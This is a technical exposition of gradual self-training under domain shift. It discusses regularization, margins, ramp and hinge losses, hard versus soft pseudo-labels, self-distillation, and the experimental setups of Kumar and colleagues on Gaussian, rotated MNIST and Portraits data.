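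The difference also matters for wrong labels. In *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification*, Akhtiamov and Ghane (2023) studied linear classifiers with more parameters than examples, trained on two Gaussian classes with a fraction of the labels flipped. They proved that a ridge penalty, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, always lowers the classification error in this setting, since it can keep the model from fitting the flipped labels exactly. Flipped labels are scattered among correct ones, so a model needs larger weights to fit them. Wrong pseudo-labels all follow from the old model's boundary, so the old model already fits every one of them without larger weights. A norm bound therefore can't identify them as noise, but it can help keep their number small.

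Without regularization, self-training can get stuck even when the data doesn't shift. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, studied self-training with the squared loss on mixtures of many clusters. Unlabelled data improved the model when there was a gap between the classes, but they proved that without a gap the unregularized algorithm gets stuck, and that a ridge penalty or early stopping can free it.

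Suppose the inputs come from a single Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a linear model with weights $w$ labels them by the sign of $w^\top x$. The average of label times input is then a positive multiple of $\Sigma w$. An unregularized least-squares fit multiplies this vector by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which recovers the direction of $w$. A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$, which is nearly a multiple of the identity for large $\lambda$, so the new weights point nearly along $\Sigma w$. Further rounds give $\Sigma^2 w$, $\Sigma^3 w$ and so on. This is power iteration, and it turns the weights towards the direction in which the inputs vary most.

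Whether the penalty helps depends on the data. If the classes differ mainly along the direction of greatest variation, the penalty leads the model to use the feature that matters. But if the lighting in a set of face photographs varies more than the faces do, it leads the model to use the lighting instead. The margin argument avoids this problem because it assumes that the shift is small and that each domain has a good classifier.

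### Neither too loose nor too tight

A larger $R$ lets some model reach a lower loss, so $\alpha^*$ falls. But it also allows a smaller margin, and the theorem gives no guarantee once $\rho R$ reaches 1. Both effects are easy to calculate in the worked example, where $\rho = \tfrac23$. The table covers all models with the lowest possible ramp loss on the intermediate domain, including those with a constant $b$.

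| Norm bound $R$ | Margin $1/R$ | $\rho R$ | Lowest ramp loss on the intermediate domain | Models with that loss, on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | some get one of the two points wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | all right, with a score of at least 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | all right, some with a score below 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 | some get both points wrong |
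| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0 | the tripled source model is among them |

With $R=2$, the weights $(0.4, 1.9)$ have zero loss on the intermediate domain but misclassify the whole target domain. Wrong models first appear among the minimizers at $R \approx 1.58$, slightly above 1.5, where the theorem stops applying. The theorem's limit on $R$ therefore could not be much higher in this example.

With $R=0.5$, no boundary between the two intermediate points can keep the required distance of 2 from both, because they are only about 2.1 apart. Every permitted model therefore misclassifies at least one of them or leaves it inside the margin. Minimizing the loss then no longer determines a unique constant $b$, since over a certain range, moving the boundary towards one point raises the loss on that point by exactly as much as it lowers the loss on the other. Some of these equally good boundaries are so close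 to one point that it crosses over at the next step. Takahashi met a related difficulty in calculations for Gaussian classes. Under a very strong penalty, the weights become so short that small fluctuations can have catastrophic effects, and predictions for infinite data may then be a poor guide to finite experiments. He therefore limited the range of penalties he considered.

If the shift is too large for any suitable $R$, the other option is to make $\rho$ smaller. Halving the shift at each step allows a norm bound twice as large. When real intermediate data are scarce, He and colleagues generate artificial domains along the shortest path between the two distributions in a feature space. They then apply gradual self-training to the longer sequence. On four benchmarks, including Portraits, this improved accuracy most when few intermediate domains were available. The method still needs a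 margin, and each extra domain adds a round of pseudo-labelling that can introduce errors.

### Why the loss needs a cap

The third step of the proof uses the fact that the loss on a wrongly labeled example is at most 1. The hinge loss has no upper limit, and Kumar and colleagues constructed an example in which a few wrong labels prevent a model trained with it from turning at all.

As in the worked example, $R=1$ and the negative points mirror the positive ones, but this time the true label is the sign of the second coordinate. Nine tenths of the positive points move from $(1,1)$ to $(\tfrac13,1)$ and then to $(-\tfrac13,1)$. The other tenth stay at $(-\tfrac12, 9)$. In the general version, a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the points stay in place, at height $(1-\alpha_0)/\alpha_0$. The source model has weights $(1,0)$, so it classifies the moving points correctly in the source data and gets the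 others wrong.

In the intermediate domain it gives the same right and wrong labels. Under the hinge loss, each point inside the margin pulls the weights along its label times its position. The near points make up 90% of the data and pull the second weight upwards with force $0.9 \times 1$. The mislabelled far points make up 10% and pull it downwards with force $0.1 \times 9$. These forces cancel, leaving only a pull along the first coordinate, so $(1,0)$ is again the best model. In the target domain, this model gets every point wrong.

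| Weights | Hinge loss on the pseudo-labels | Ramp loss on the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the old model | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| $(0,1)$, right in all three domains | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The far points add at most 0.1 to the total ramp loss, so the loss is lower if the model ignores them and fits the other 90% with a full margin. Any model that does this has a first weight between 0 and 0.6, by the earlier calculation with the coordinates exchanged, and classifies the target correctly.

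The usual filter for low confidence would not help the hinge loss here. The old model labels the far points wrongly with confidence 1/2 and the near points correctly with confidence only 1/3, so discarding the least confident tenth of the batch would remove correct labels.

The example needs extreme inputs, however. If only 1% of the points are mislabelled, they have to lie 99 units out to cancel the influence of the rest. Pixel intensities have a fixed range, which limits this influence and may be one reason the hinge loss works well in practice despite the counterexample. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that covers the hinge loss and most other common losses. It is compatible with the counterexample because it adds an amount proportional to the shift at every step. For steps as large as those in the example, the bound allows even a fixed classifier's loss to rise by up to 0.94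 per step, so it does not rule out complete failure.

### What takes the place of the norm bound in a neural network

Kumar and colleagues penalized the weights directly only in their synthetic experiment. Their image networks used dropout and batch normalization, which do not limit the norm of the weights. Other regularization techniques differ in how well they stop a model from lowering its loss by scaling up its weights.

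Weight decay comes closest to the norm bound $R$. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, with strength $\lambda$. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that gradient descent lowers the penalized loss whenever the weights are longer than a radius proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the penalty acts like a soft version of $R$. The theorem does not guarantee that the training loss without the penalty also falls.

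In the worked example, weight decay removes $(-0.3,0.9)$, the part of the source weights that makes the model fail on the target. Training on the intermediate data alone would never shrink this part, but with weight decay each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, it halves in about 350 steps. If training runs long enough, any positive $\lambda$ leads to weights along $(1,\tfrac13)$, which classify the target correctly, but a small $\lambda$ has little effect in a short run.

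The margin argument depends on how fast the score changes as the input moves. In a deep network, the layers determine this rate jointly, so the norm of the weights measures it only indirectly. Wang and colleagues assume a limit on the rate, as Kumar and colleagues do in their conference version, but the assumption does not determine which training technique would enforce it.

Dropout favors models that spread their evidence over several features, which is not the same as favoring a large margin. Suppose training drops each of the two coordinates in the worked example independently with probability one half. A model with weights $(0,c)$ has a score of zero whenever the second coordinate is missing, so its logistic loss on hard labels never falls below $\tfrac12\log 2 \approx 0.35$, however large $c$ is. A model that uses both coordinates has a score of zero only when both are missing, so its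 loss can approach 0.17. Scaled copies of the old model are therefore no longer optimal, and training favors using the first coordinate. But weights along $(1,3)$, which take equal evidence from both coordinates in the intermediate domain, score exactly zero on the target points.

Batch normalization cancels any growth in the weights that feed into it, but a network can still become more confident if the weights after it grow. Batch normalization may also help in a way unrelated to margins, since it recomputes means and variances on each new batch, which can cancel a drift such as a uniform change in brightness. Kumar and colleagues switched dropout and batch normalization off together, so their comparison does not show which of the two mattered or why.

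Another technique, consistency regularization, asks a model to give similar outputs for an input and a perturbed copy of it. Oymak and Gulcu describe methods that combine it with pseudo-labels, such as FixMatch. Its connection with the margin is direct. If a linear model has to keep its label under every perturbation of length up to $r$, then each point must satisfy

$$y\,(w^\top x + b) - r\,\|w\|_2 > 0,$$

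which means a distance of more than $r$ from the boundary. Multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies both terms and changes nothing, so scaling is no help. In the worked example, the source model keeps its labels only up to perturbations of 1/3, whatever its length. Practical systems perturb images by cropping, shifting or recolouring them, which tests some directions and leaves others untested. One would expect the most benefit when the perturbations resemble the drift, as small rotations would for the rotated digits.

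The effect of early stopping depends on where training starts. It keeps the weights short if training starts from zero, but it keeps the old boundary if training starts from long old weights, because long weights turn slowly. *Model Adaptation* (2025) penalizes the squared distance between the current weights and the source model's weights when adapting without source data. This penalty becomes ordinary weight decay if the source weights are set to zero. The paper reports better adaptation in most cases, but only for a single move from source to target. Over a long drift, the model should not stay near the source model. In their analysis of Gaussian classes, Kumar and colleagues bound the norm and also require each new weight vector to lie within a distance of 1/2 of the previous one, because the objective has several minima and only the nearby one is right.

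Later work on gradual shift has done little to separate the effects of these techniques. Wang and colleagues kept batch normalization and a dropout rate of one half for all four datasets. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) identifies two main directions in recent research, generating intermediate domains and developing robust ways to adapt across them. Comparing weight decay, dropout and consistency on the same drifting data, and measuring margin as well as accuracy, would show whether margin is the common factor.

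### When the penalty acts too often

A penalty that does little harm once can do a lot when training repeats it on its own output. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied self-distillation, in which a model of the same design learns from the predictions of its predecessor on the same inputs. They analysed regression with a penalty on complicated functions. The model can be written as a sum of basic patterns, each with an eigenvalue $d_k$ that is large for simple patterns and small for intricate ones. One round of training multiplies the part of the labels that follows pattern $k$ by

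$$\frac{d_k}{c + d_k},$$

where $c > 0$ grows with the strength of the penalty. Since the next round starts from the shrunken labels, the factors multiply. With $c = 0.1$, a pattern with $d_k = 1$ keeps 62% of its size after five rounds, while one with $d_k = 0.1$ keeps 3%. In their set-up $c$ also changes from round to round. Each model has to fit its labels to a fixed tolerance, and as the labels shrink, the tolerance becomes looser in relative terms. Eventually the zero function is within it, and every later model is zero.

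In an example with eleven noisy samples of a sine curve, self-distillation first improved the fit by smoothing out the noise. Further rounds flattened the curve until it collapsed to zero after a few rounds. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour images, behaved similarly. Over more than ten rounds, test accuracy first rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Networks that stopped training at the same training loss performed differently, which supports the claim that repetition has an effect of its own. The theory covers regression and very wide networks, so these results suggest, but don't prove, that it extends to ordinary networks.

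At the opposite extreme, where the tolerance is exactly zero, the first model reproduces its labels perfectly and every later round returns the same model. Some penalty is necessary for useful change, but too many penalized rounds remove structure that the model should keep.

Repetition can also help. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, found that in linear regression, several rounds can reduce the excess error of a single round by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions. On real regression tasks, they measured error reductions of up to 47%. These gains apply to fixed datasets with noisy true labels, where held-out labels are available for choosing the penalty strength and the number of rounds.

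Gradual self-training has less freedom because the number of batches determines how often the penalty acts, which is eight times on Portraits, including the target batch. Kumar and colleagues chose the length of training using only labelled source data, since later labels would not exist in a real application. Hard pseudo-labels prevent the collapse to zero because each round starts again from labels of full size, $-1$ or $+1$, but they do not prevent the loss of detail. If a penalized model is too simple to fit a small group of unusual portraits, it gives them the label of their neighbours. The next model learns that label as if it were true, and no later batch has true labels to correct it.

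## What hardening a label adds and what it throws away

One equation captures the difference between a hard and a soft label. Suppose the old model gives an example the score $z$. Its doubt about the example is $q = \sigma(-|z|)$, the probability of the class it did not choose, which is at most one half. Let $m$ be the new model's score, counted as positive when it agrees with the old prediction. The logistic losses on the two kinds of label then satisfy

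$$L_{\text{hard}} = L_{\text{soft}} - q\,m.$$

The soft loss is lowest when the new model repeats the old score, so soft labels alone leave the old model optimal. The extra term lowers the loss as $m$ increases, most steeply where the old model was least sure. Hard labels therefore push the new model to be more confident than the old one. Hardening also discards $q$, so the next model trains on the same label for an example with a probability of 51% as for one with a probability of 99%.

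This demand for confidence lowers the unlabeled loss. Let $\phi$ be any loss that never rises as the score in favour of the label rises, such as the ramp, hinge or logistic loss. If $\theta'$ is the result of self-training $\theta$ with hard labels on a distribution $P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(|M_{\theta'}(x)|\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(\mathrm{sign}(M_\theta(x))\,M_{\theta'}(x)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(|M_\theta(x)|\big).$$

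The first inequality holds because a number is never larger than its absolute value. The second holds because $\theta'$ has the lowest loss on the old model's labels among a set of candidates that includes the old model. Kumar and colleagues take the result from a 2003 paper by Amini and Gallinari. In the worked example with $R = 1$, one round of self-training on the intermediate domain lowers the unlabeled ramp loss from 2/3 to zero.

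If the weights cannot grow, the model can lower the unlabeled loss only by moving the boundary from crowded regions to sparser ones. However, the loss does not use the true labels. A model with $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives every input a score of 1 and labels it positive, so its unlabeled ramp loss is zero on any data. Self-training avoids that model only as long as the pseudo-labels contain enough of both classes.

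### Entropy and temperature

Entropy minimization is a related way to learn from unlabelled data. It adjusts a classifier until its predictions are as decisive as possible, by lowering the average entropy of its output probabilities, $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. With $p = \sigma(z)$, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the score is

$$-\,z\,p\,(1-p),$$

so gradient descent pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Entropy has the same formula as the log loss of a model on its own soft labels. The difference is that self-training holds the labels fixed, which makes the gradient zero, while entropy minimization also differentiates through the labels. All of its gradient comes from there.

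Sharpening by temperature links the two methods. In the notation of Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, the pseudo-label is

$$\sigma(\beta z),$$

where the inverse temperature $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature, so the hard label is the limit of infinite $\beta$. A sharpened label removes part of the doubt, from $q$ down to $q_\beta = \sigma(-\beta|z|)$, so the reward for confidence has strength $q - q_\beta$. For $\beta$ slightly above 1, this is approximately $(\beta-1)\,|z|\,p(1-p)$, which is the entropy gradient times a small constant. Slight sharpening, with the labels refreshed after every training step, is therefore entropy minimization with a small learning rate.

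The table gives the initial push towards a more confident score for several kinds of label.

| Old score | Soft label, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=10$ | Hard label | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.206 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.371 | 0.378 | 0.118 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.071 |

Training on hard labels has the strongest effect on the examples nearest the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is close to one half. Entropy minimization has little effect on those examples and acts mainly on moderately confident ones.

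The match between self-training and entropy minimization depends on how often the labels change. Takahashi cites a 2020 result by Chen and colleagues that the two methods coincide if the model relabels the data after each gradient step. He calls the connection vague when the labels stay fixed until training has finished. Gradual self-training keeps its labels fixed in this way, since it labels each batch once.

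Self-training with sharpened labels still needs regularization. Without a penalty, the log loss on a label of $\sigma(\beta z)$ is lowest when the new score is $\beta z$, and a linear model reaches this by multiplying its weights by $\beta$. Five rounds at $\beta = 2$ make the weights 32 times larger without moving the decision boundary.

### Soft labels with a weight penalty

A weight penalty can also work without sharpening, at least in the worked example, though Kumar and colleagues do not make this calculation. A vanishingly small penalty on the squared length of the weights selects the shortest weight vector that matches the old scores, $(0.3, 0.1)$. Soft-label training from zero weights reaches the same model, which is right on the whole target domain. A larger penalty shortens the weights further but keeps their direction, so the predicted labels stay the same. With a strength of 0.1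 (that is, $0.05\,\|w\|_2^2$ added to the average loss), the target score is about 0.20.

But soft labels cannot restore the confidence the model loses as the data drifts. The model's score on the positive point is 1 in the source domain, 1/3 in the intermediate domain and 0.27 in the target. Hard labels would have trained the model toward a high score again at each step.

How fast confidence fades depends on the path of the drift. If the two points kept a constant distance from the origin and rotated by an angle $\vartheta$ per domain, each round would multiply the score by $\cos\vartheta$. Twenty steps of 3 degrees would reduce the score by less than 3%, while five steps of 30 degrees would roughly halve it. The predictions would remain correct in both cases. But when scores are low, a small error in the constant $b$ is enough to put a whole class on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

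The example is also favourable to soft labels, because its two points lie on a single line and leave the model free in every other direction. When the data vary in all directions, a vanishing penalty changes nothing. A small positive penalty of strength $\lambda$ then moves the weights only slightly, to

$$w' \approx w - \lambda\,H^{-1} w,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the soft-label loss at the old weights. $H$ is large in directions in which the data vary a lot, so the penalty shrinks the weights least there and most where the data vary little. The weights get shorter, but they also turn slowly towards the directions of large variation. Whether many such small turns add up to a good classifier is the question that Takahashi's calculations address.

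### A few large steps or many small ones

Takahashi studied a linear classifier on two classes. Each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud with noise variance $\Delta$, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. The classifier goes through gradual self-training with a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and a fresh batch in each of $T$ rounds, except that the class centres do not move.

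He let the number of input dimensions and the number of examples grow together, keeping $\alpha_U$ examples per dimension in each unlabelled batch. In this limit, a few equations for summary quantities, such as the length of the weights and their alignment with the class centres, determine the error. This let him search quickly for the best penalty and the best threshold for discarding low-confidence examples, which would be very slow with simulated data.

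The equations come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Averaging over random data is hard because a normalizing constant appears in the denominator, so the method calculates the average for $n$ copies of the system, where $n$ is a whole number, and then extrapolates the formula to $n = 0$. No general proof justifies the extrapolation, so Takahashi calls his results predictions rather than theorems. For convex problems like this one, rigorous methods have often confirmed such results later. His simulations with 8,192 dimensions and 16 rounds also agreed well with the equations.

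With few rounds, the best strategy is to train on the pseudo-labels the model is surest of, which are close to hard labels, and to change the model a lot in each round. With many rounds, the best penalty shrinks as a power of $T$, and soft labels become essential because they keep each change small. When the classes are equally common, the final error comes close to that of a model trained on the same number of examples with true labels.

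Small steps work better in the long run because they add almost no noise. The old model fits its own soft labels exactly, so a new batch leaves no random residual for the next model to fit. In Takahashi's expansion, the useful change per round is proportional to $\lambda$, while the variance of the noise is proportional to $\lambda^2$. Over $1/\lambda$ rounds, the useful changes add up to a substantial amount, while the variance adds up to only about $\lambda$.

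For the squared loss he found a closed formula. Let $M$ be the squared cosine of the angle between the weights and the line through the class centres, and let $V = 4\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the positive class. If $s$ is the penalty multiplied by the number of rounds, then

$$M(s) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/M_0 - 1)\,e^{-s/\tau_M}}, \qquad \tau_M = \frac{\Delta\,(\alpha_U-1)(\Delta+V)}{2V}.$$

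The formula is consistent with the argument about directions of variation. The data have variance $\Delta+V$ along the line through the centres and $\Delta$ in every other direction, so the useful part of the weights shrinks more slowly than the rest. The formula requires each batch to have more examples than dimensions ($\alpha_U > 1$). In the numerical results for the logistic loss, self-training also became catastrophically bad when batches were too small.

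Takahashi's parameter values show how slow this is. With $\Delta = 0.75^2$, two examples per dimension, equally common classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the formula predicts that weights starting 45 degrees from the best direction will be about 42 degrees away after eight rounds and 6 degrees away after 200. By round 200, the weights have lost nearly three quarters of their useful component.

A hard-label learner in the same setting improves much faster but ends with a higher error. Takahashi does not work out this comparison, but it is easy to do for the simplest learner, which sets its weights to the average of label times input, as a very strong penalty would. Its weights go from 45 degrees off to about 33 in one round and to about 28 within a few more. They then stop improving, because each round starts again from one small batch and the sampling noise in that batch prevents further progress.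 The resulting error rate is about 12%, against 9% for the best possible classifier.

#### Unequal classes

The small-step strategy fails when one class is more common than the other. The penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant $b$, and fitting $b$ freely keeps the average score the same from round to round, so $b$ accounts for more of that average as the weights shrink. Suppose 20% of the examples are positive and the model starts with $b = 0$. Under the squared-loss formulas, the model misclassifies the centre of the positive class once the useful part of the weights has fallen below 37.5% of its initial size. In the limit, it assigns every example to the majority class, although its weights point in exactly the right direction. Even with 49.5% positive examples, the gap between self-training and training on true labels did not close.

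Takahashi proposed two remedies. The first gradually hardens the labels by multiplying the old score by $1 + at$ in round $t$ before turning it into a probability, which restores the length that the penalty removes. The second keeps $b$ at the value it had after training on the labelled data. With both changes, self-training nearly matched supervised learning even when only 20% of the examples were positive. The best $a$ was larger when there were fewer rounds, so a short run should harden its labels quickly.

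#### What carries over to drifting data

These numerical results are all for data that do not drift. The derivation showing that the weights turn towards the right direction allows the noise and the class shares to vary between rounds, but it requires the class centres to stay fixed. A gradual shift usually moves the centres, and weights that turn slowly can then lag behind the right direction.

Under the same approximation, if the line through the centres rotates, the penalty can turn the weights by at most $\lambda/(4\tau_M)$ radians per round. For the values above, that is a third of a degree, so a model with $\lambda = 0.01$ would fall further and further behind centres that rotate by one degree per round. The hard-label learner would keep up even at 5 degrees per round, which would add at most about one degree to its error in direction.

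When self-training runs one round per batch, the number of batches in the drift also sets the number of rounds. Portraits has eight batches, which puts it closer to Takahashi's short runs, where hard-leaning labels work better. Splitting the batches to get more rounds would leave fewer examples in each and could bring back the instability of small batches.

His remedies need similar caution. Fixing $b$ makes sense when the classes stay in place, but $b$ needs a new value if both classes move the same way, as when photographs get brighter. He also chose $a$ and the penalty to minimize the final error, which can't be measured on a target domain without labels. Two general conclusions still apply. A weight penalty makes soft labels useful, and the best degree of hardness depends on how many rounds there are and how far each must move the model.

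### Hard labels as a filter for noise

Work on noisy labels gives a second reason why hardening can help. A model trains on labels, some of them wrong, then predicts labels for the same examples and trains again on its predictions. If the errors are random, the model cannot fit them all in the first round, so its predictions may be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that retraining a linear classifier on its own hard predictions can make it more accurate. They assume that a linear boundary separates the two classes with margin $\gamma$ and that each given label is wrong with probability $p < \tfrac12$. Both the first model and the retrained one are averages of label times input. The first model's error shrinks exponentially, with an exponent proportional to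 $(1-2p)^2$. The dominant term in the bound on the retrained model's error has an exponent roughly proportional to $1-2p$. With 45% of the labels wrong, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so up to constants, retraining makes the exponent ten times larger.

The theorem covers only very noisy labels, with $p$ within some unspecified constant of one half. It also limits the number of examples $n$. For $d$ input dimensions, let $k = d/(1-2p)^2$. If we ignore constants, the margin and the spread of the data, $n$ must be between about $k \log k$ and $d\,k$. For $d = 100$ and $p = 0.45$, this range is about 92,000 to a million examples. Below the range, the first model is not reliable enough to improve on its labels. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may come from their method of proof.

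How well the classes are separated matters as much as the amount of label noise. In a simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%, because the first model corrected many wrong labels far from the decision boundary. Retraining did not improve accuracy when the classes were poorly separated, even with the same amount of noise and the same number of examples.

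The experiments used labels randomized to protect privacy. A parameter $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise, and smaller values mean more noise. The experiments compared retraining on all predicted labels with retraining only on examples where the predicted and given labels agreed.

| Data set | $\epsilon$ | First model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained where both labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
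| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| DomainNet | 3 | 23.6% | 29.2% | 36.3% |

In the first row, only 33% of the given labels were right, compared with 59% of the predicted labels and 76% of the labels on which the two agreed. Only 31% of the training examples had matching labels, but the higher accuracy outweighed the smaller number of examples. Under gradual shift, there are no given labels after the source domain, so predicted labels can't be checked this way.

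Das and colleagues' theorem compares hard-label retraining with no retraining, so it doesn't show whether soft labels would do as well. Takanami and colleagues studied this question with overlapping Gaussian classes. They flipped a fraction of the labels at random, calculated the error with the replica method, and searched for the best penalties and temperatures at each stage. Their method is self-distillation, so every stage reuses the same inputs.

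When no labels were wrong, one stage of retraining reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. The information in soft labels about which examples are doubtful, often called dark knowledge, therefore helped little on its own. When many labels were wrong, retraining reduced the error much more, and hard labels achieved nearly all of that reduction. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage when there was little noise or little data, but the total gain was then small.

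They then tested the result on real images by taking ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and retraining only the last layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped. With ResNet-18 and a medium number of examples, self-distillation improved performance by about 5%, and hard labels gave a substantial part of that gain. The relative value of soft labels grew as the number of examples fell, as the theory predicts. Gains with ResNet-50 were smaller because the first model was already better. The experiment used only one pair of classes and a linear layer on fixed features, so it supports the theory only for models of that kind.

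Repeating the procedure a few times helped. With 40% of the labels wrong and at least ten examples per dimension, three stages brought the error almost to the level of training on clean labels. But too many stages did harm. Under a very strong penalty and with equally common classes, if the number of examples per dimension is below $\Delta^2$, the error tends to 50%, the rate of random guessing, as stages are added. This happens because each stage multiplies the weights by the same data matrix, as in power iteration, which turns them towards the direction in which the sample varies most. With too few examples, that direction is noise. Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping after the first few stages, when the weights' alignment with the class centres peaks.

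The analysis of repeated stages covers only the squared loss, where hardness has no meaning because the model's labels are linear in its scores. Its warning about too many stages therefore applies to repetition and does not favour hard or soft labels. The warning also depends on reusing the same examples. A gradual shift brings a new batch each time, so the noise in one sample cannot build up this way.

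The lesson about denoising has another limit for drifting data. Hardening corrects errors scattered among examples the model otherwise gets right, so it could help with errors in the source labels, such as those the automatic classifier may have left in Portraits. But the wrong pseudo-labels that drift produces lie together on one side of an outdated boundary, and hardening assigns full certainty to each of them.

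### When certainty is a mistake

The main objection to hard labels is the certainty they add. Suppose a group of nearly identical photographs is 60% female, and the model gives each one a 60% probability of being female, which is the best possible estimate. Hardening labels them all female, and the next model may learn to give each a 98% probability of being female. Its accuracy on the group is still 60%, but its average log loss on the true labels rises from 0.67 to 1.58. A filter that drops low-confidence examples would have removed the group before this round but would keep it in the next.

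A model that learns its own mistakes as facts becomes more confident in them, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. Soft labels do not correct the mistakes, but they preserve the model's uncertainty about them, so later evidence can correct them more easily. Confidence-regularized self-training, a method from 2019, softens the pseudo-labels or penalizes very confident outputs so that the model does not commit fully to labels that may be wrong.

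Which label is closer to the truth depends on how often the model is right. Take the examples to which the old model gives a probability $p$, and suppose that it is right on a share $a$ of them. The ideal label would be $a$. The soft label misses this by $|a - p|$ and the hard label by $1 - a$, so hardening brings the label closer whenever

$$a > \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

In the intermediate domain of the worked example, $p$ is 0.58 and $a$ is 1, so the hard label is exactly right. This is typical when well-separated classes shift gradually, because points move towards the old boundary and their scores fall before any of them crosses it. The model is then underconfident, and hardening corrects this. If the classes overlap or points have already crossed the boundary, $a$ can be close to $p$ or below it, and hardening makes the labels worse.

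### Does good calibration make the two labels equivalent?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 70%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, use calibration to explain why soft labels do badly in practice. They adapt a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, from a labelled to an unlabelled domain in a single step. Replacing hard pseudo-labels with soft ones severely reduced performance. They argue that hard and soft labels have the same expected loss under perfect calibration, so any gap between them must show that the network is poorly calibrated.

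The equality is correct for a different kind of hard label than the one they use. They obtain the expected hard-label loss by averaging over the true probabilities of the classes:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{hard}}] = \sum_c P(y=c \mid x)\,\big(-\log p'_c\big),$$

where $p'_c$ is the new model's probability for class $c$. This is the expected loss when someone draws the label at random, choosing class $c$ with its true probability. But the hard label in self-training is always the most probable class. For a given input it involves no chance, and its loss is simply $-\log p'$ for that class.

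Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, the old model is perfectly calibrated, and the new model gives the same probabilities. The loss is 0.67 on the soft label and 0.51 on the hard label. More importantly, the soft loss is lowest when the new model gives the more likely class 60%, while the hard loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%. The difference between the two losses is the term $q\,m$ introduced at the start, here $0.4 \times 0.405 = 0.16$, and calibration does not remove it. It is zero for every new model only when the old model gives one class a probability of 100%, so that the soft label is already hard.

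Even a perfectly calibrated model would stay the same when trained on its own soft labels, unless something else changed it, while hard labels would still change it. Li and colleagues therefore can't infer poor calibration from the gap between hard and soft labels. Their networks may well be poorly calibrated in the new domain, and they present separate measurements that support this.

Calibration is a much weaker condition than knowing the true class probabilities for every input, but they also treat the two as the same. If two classes are equally common, a model that answers 50% for every image is perfectly calibrated. Its soft labels give the next model no information about which class an image belongs to, and its hard labels are arbitrary.

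The method Li and colleagues built on this argument does not depend on the equality. A small additional network chooses a temperature for each pixel. The system takes a trial training step with the resulting soft labels, checks whether the step lowered the loss on a mixture of true source labels and hard target labels, and adjusts the temperatures accordingly. Hard labels therefore help decide how sharp the soft ones become. They report better calibration and segmentation as a result. Part of the check relies on labelled source images staying relevant while the model adapts, but after a long gradual shift these images no longer resemble the current data.

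## What the ablation experiments measured

An ablation experiment removes one part of a method and measures how much worse the method does without it. Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training with hard labels but no regularization, and with regularization but soft labels instead of hard ones. In theory, either variant can leave the model unchanged. In the experiments, both usually adapted to some extent, but on rotated digits their accuracy was about 40 percentage points below that of the full method.

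### The data and the models

The February 2020 preprint used three data sets. One is synthetic, with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions. Kumar and colleagues drew a random starting centre and final centre for each class, then moved the class in a straight line between them while changing its spread. Random directions in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a boundary that separates the classes at the start is useless at the end. Each centre moves only about 1.4 units per batch, while the two centres stay roughly 10 units or more apart and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.32 in any direction, so a classifier that keeps up with the drift should make almost no errors.

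In the MNIST experiment, the labelled source images are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees. The angle of the intermediate images rises steadily from 5 to 60 degrees, so one batch covers about 2.6 degrees. Each image appears at only one angle, so the model can't follow a single digit as it turns. The task has ten classes, but the theory covers only two.

Kumar and colleagues used half of the first 2,000 Portraits photographs for training and the other half for validation. They shrank all the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels.

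| | Gaussian | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training examples | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlabelled intermediate examples | 5,000 | 42,000 | 14,000 |
| Batch size | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Intermediate batches | 10 | 21 | 7 |
| Passes through each batch | 100 | 10 | 20 |
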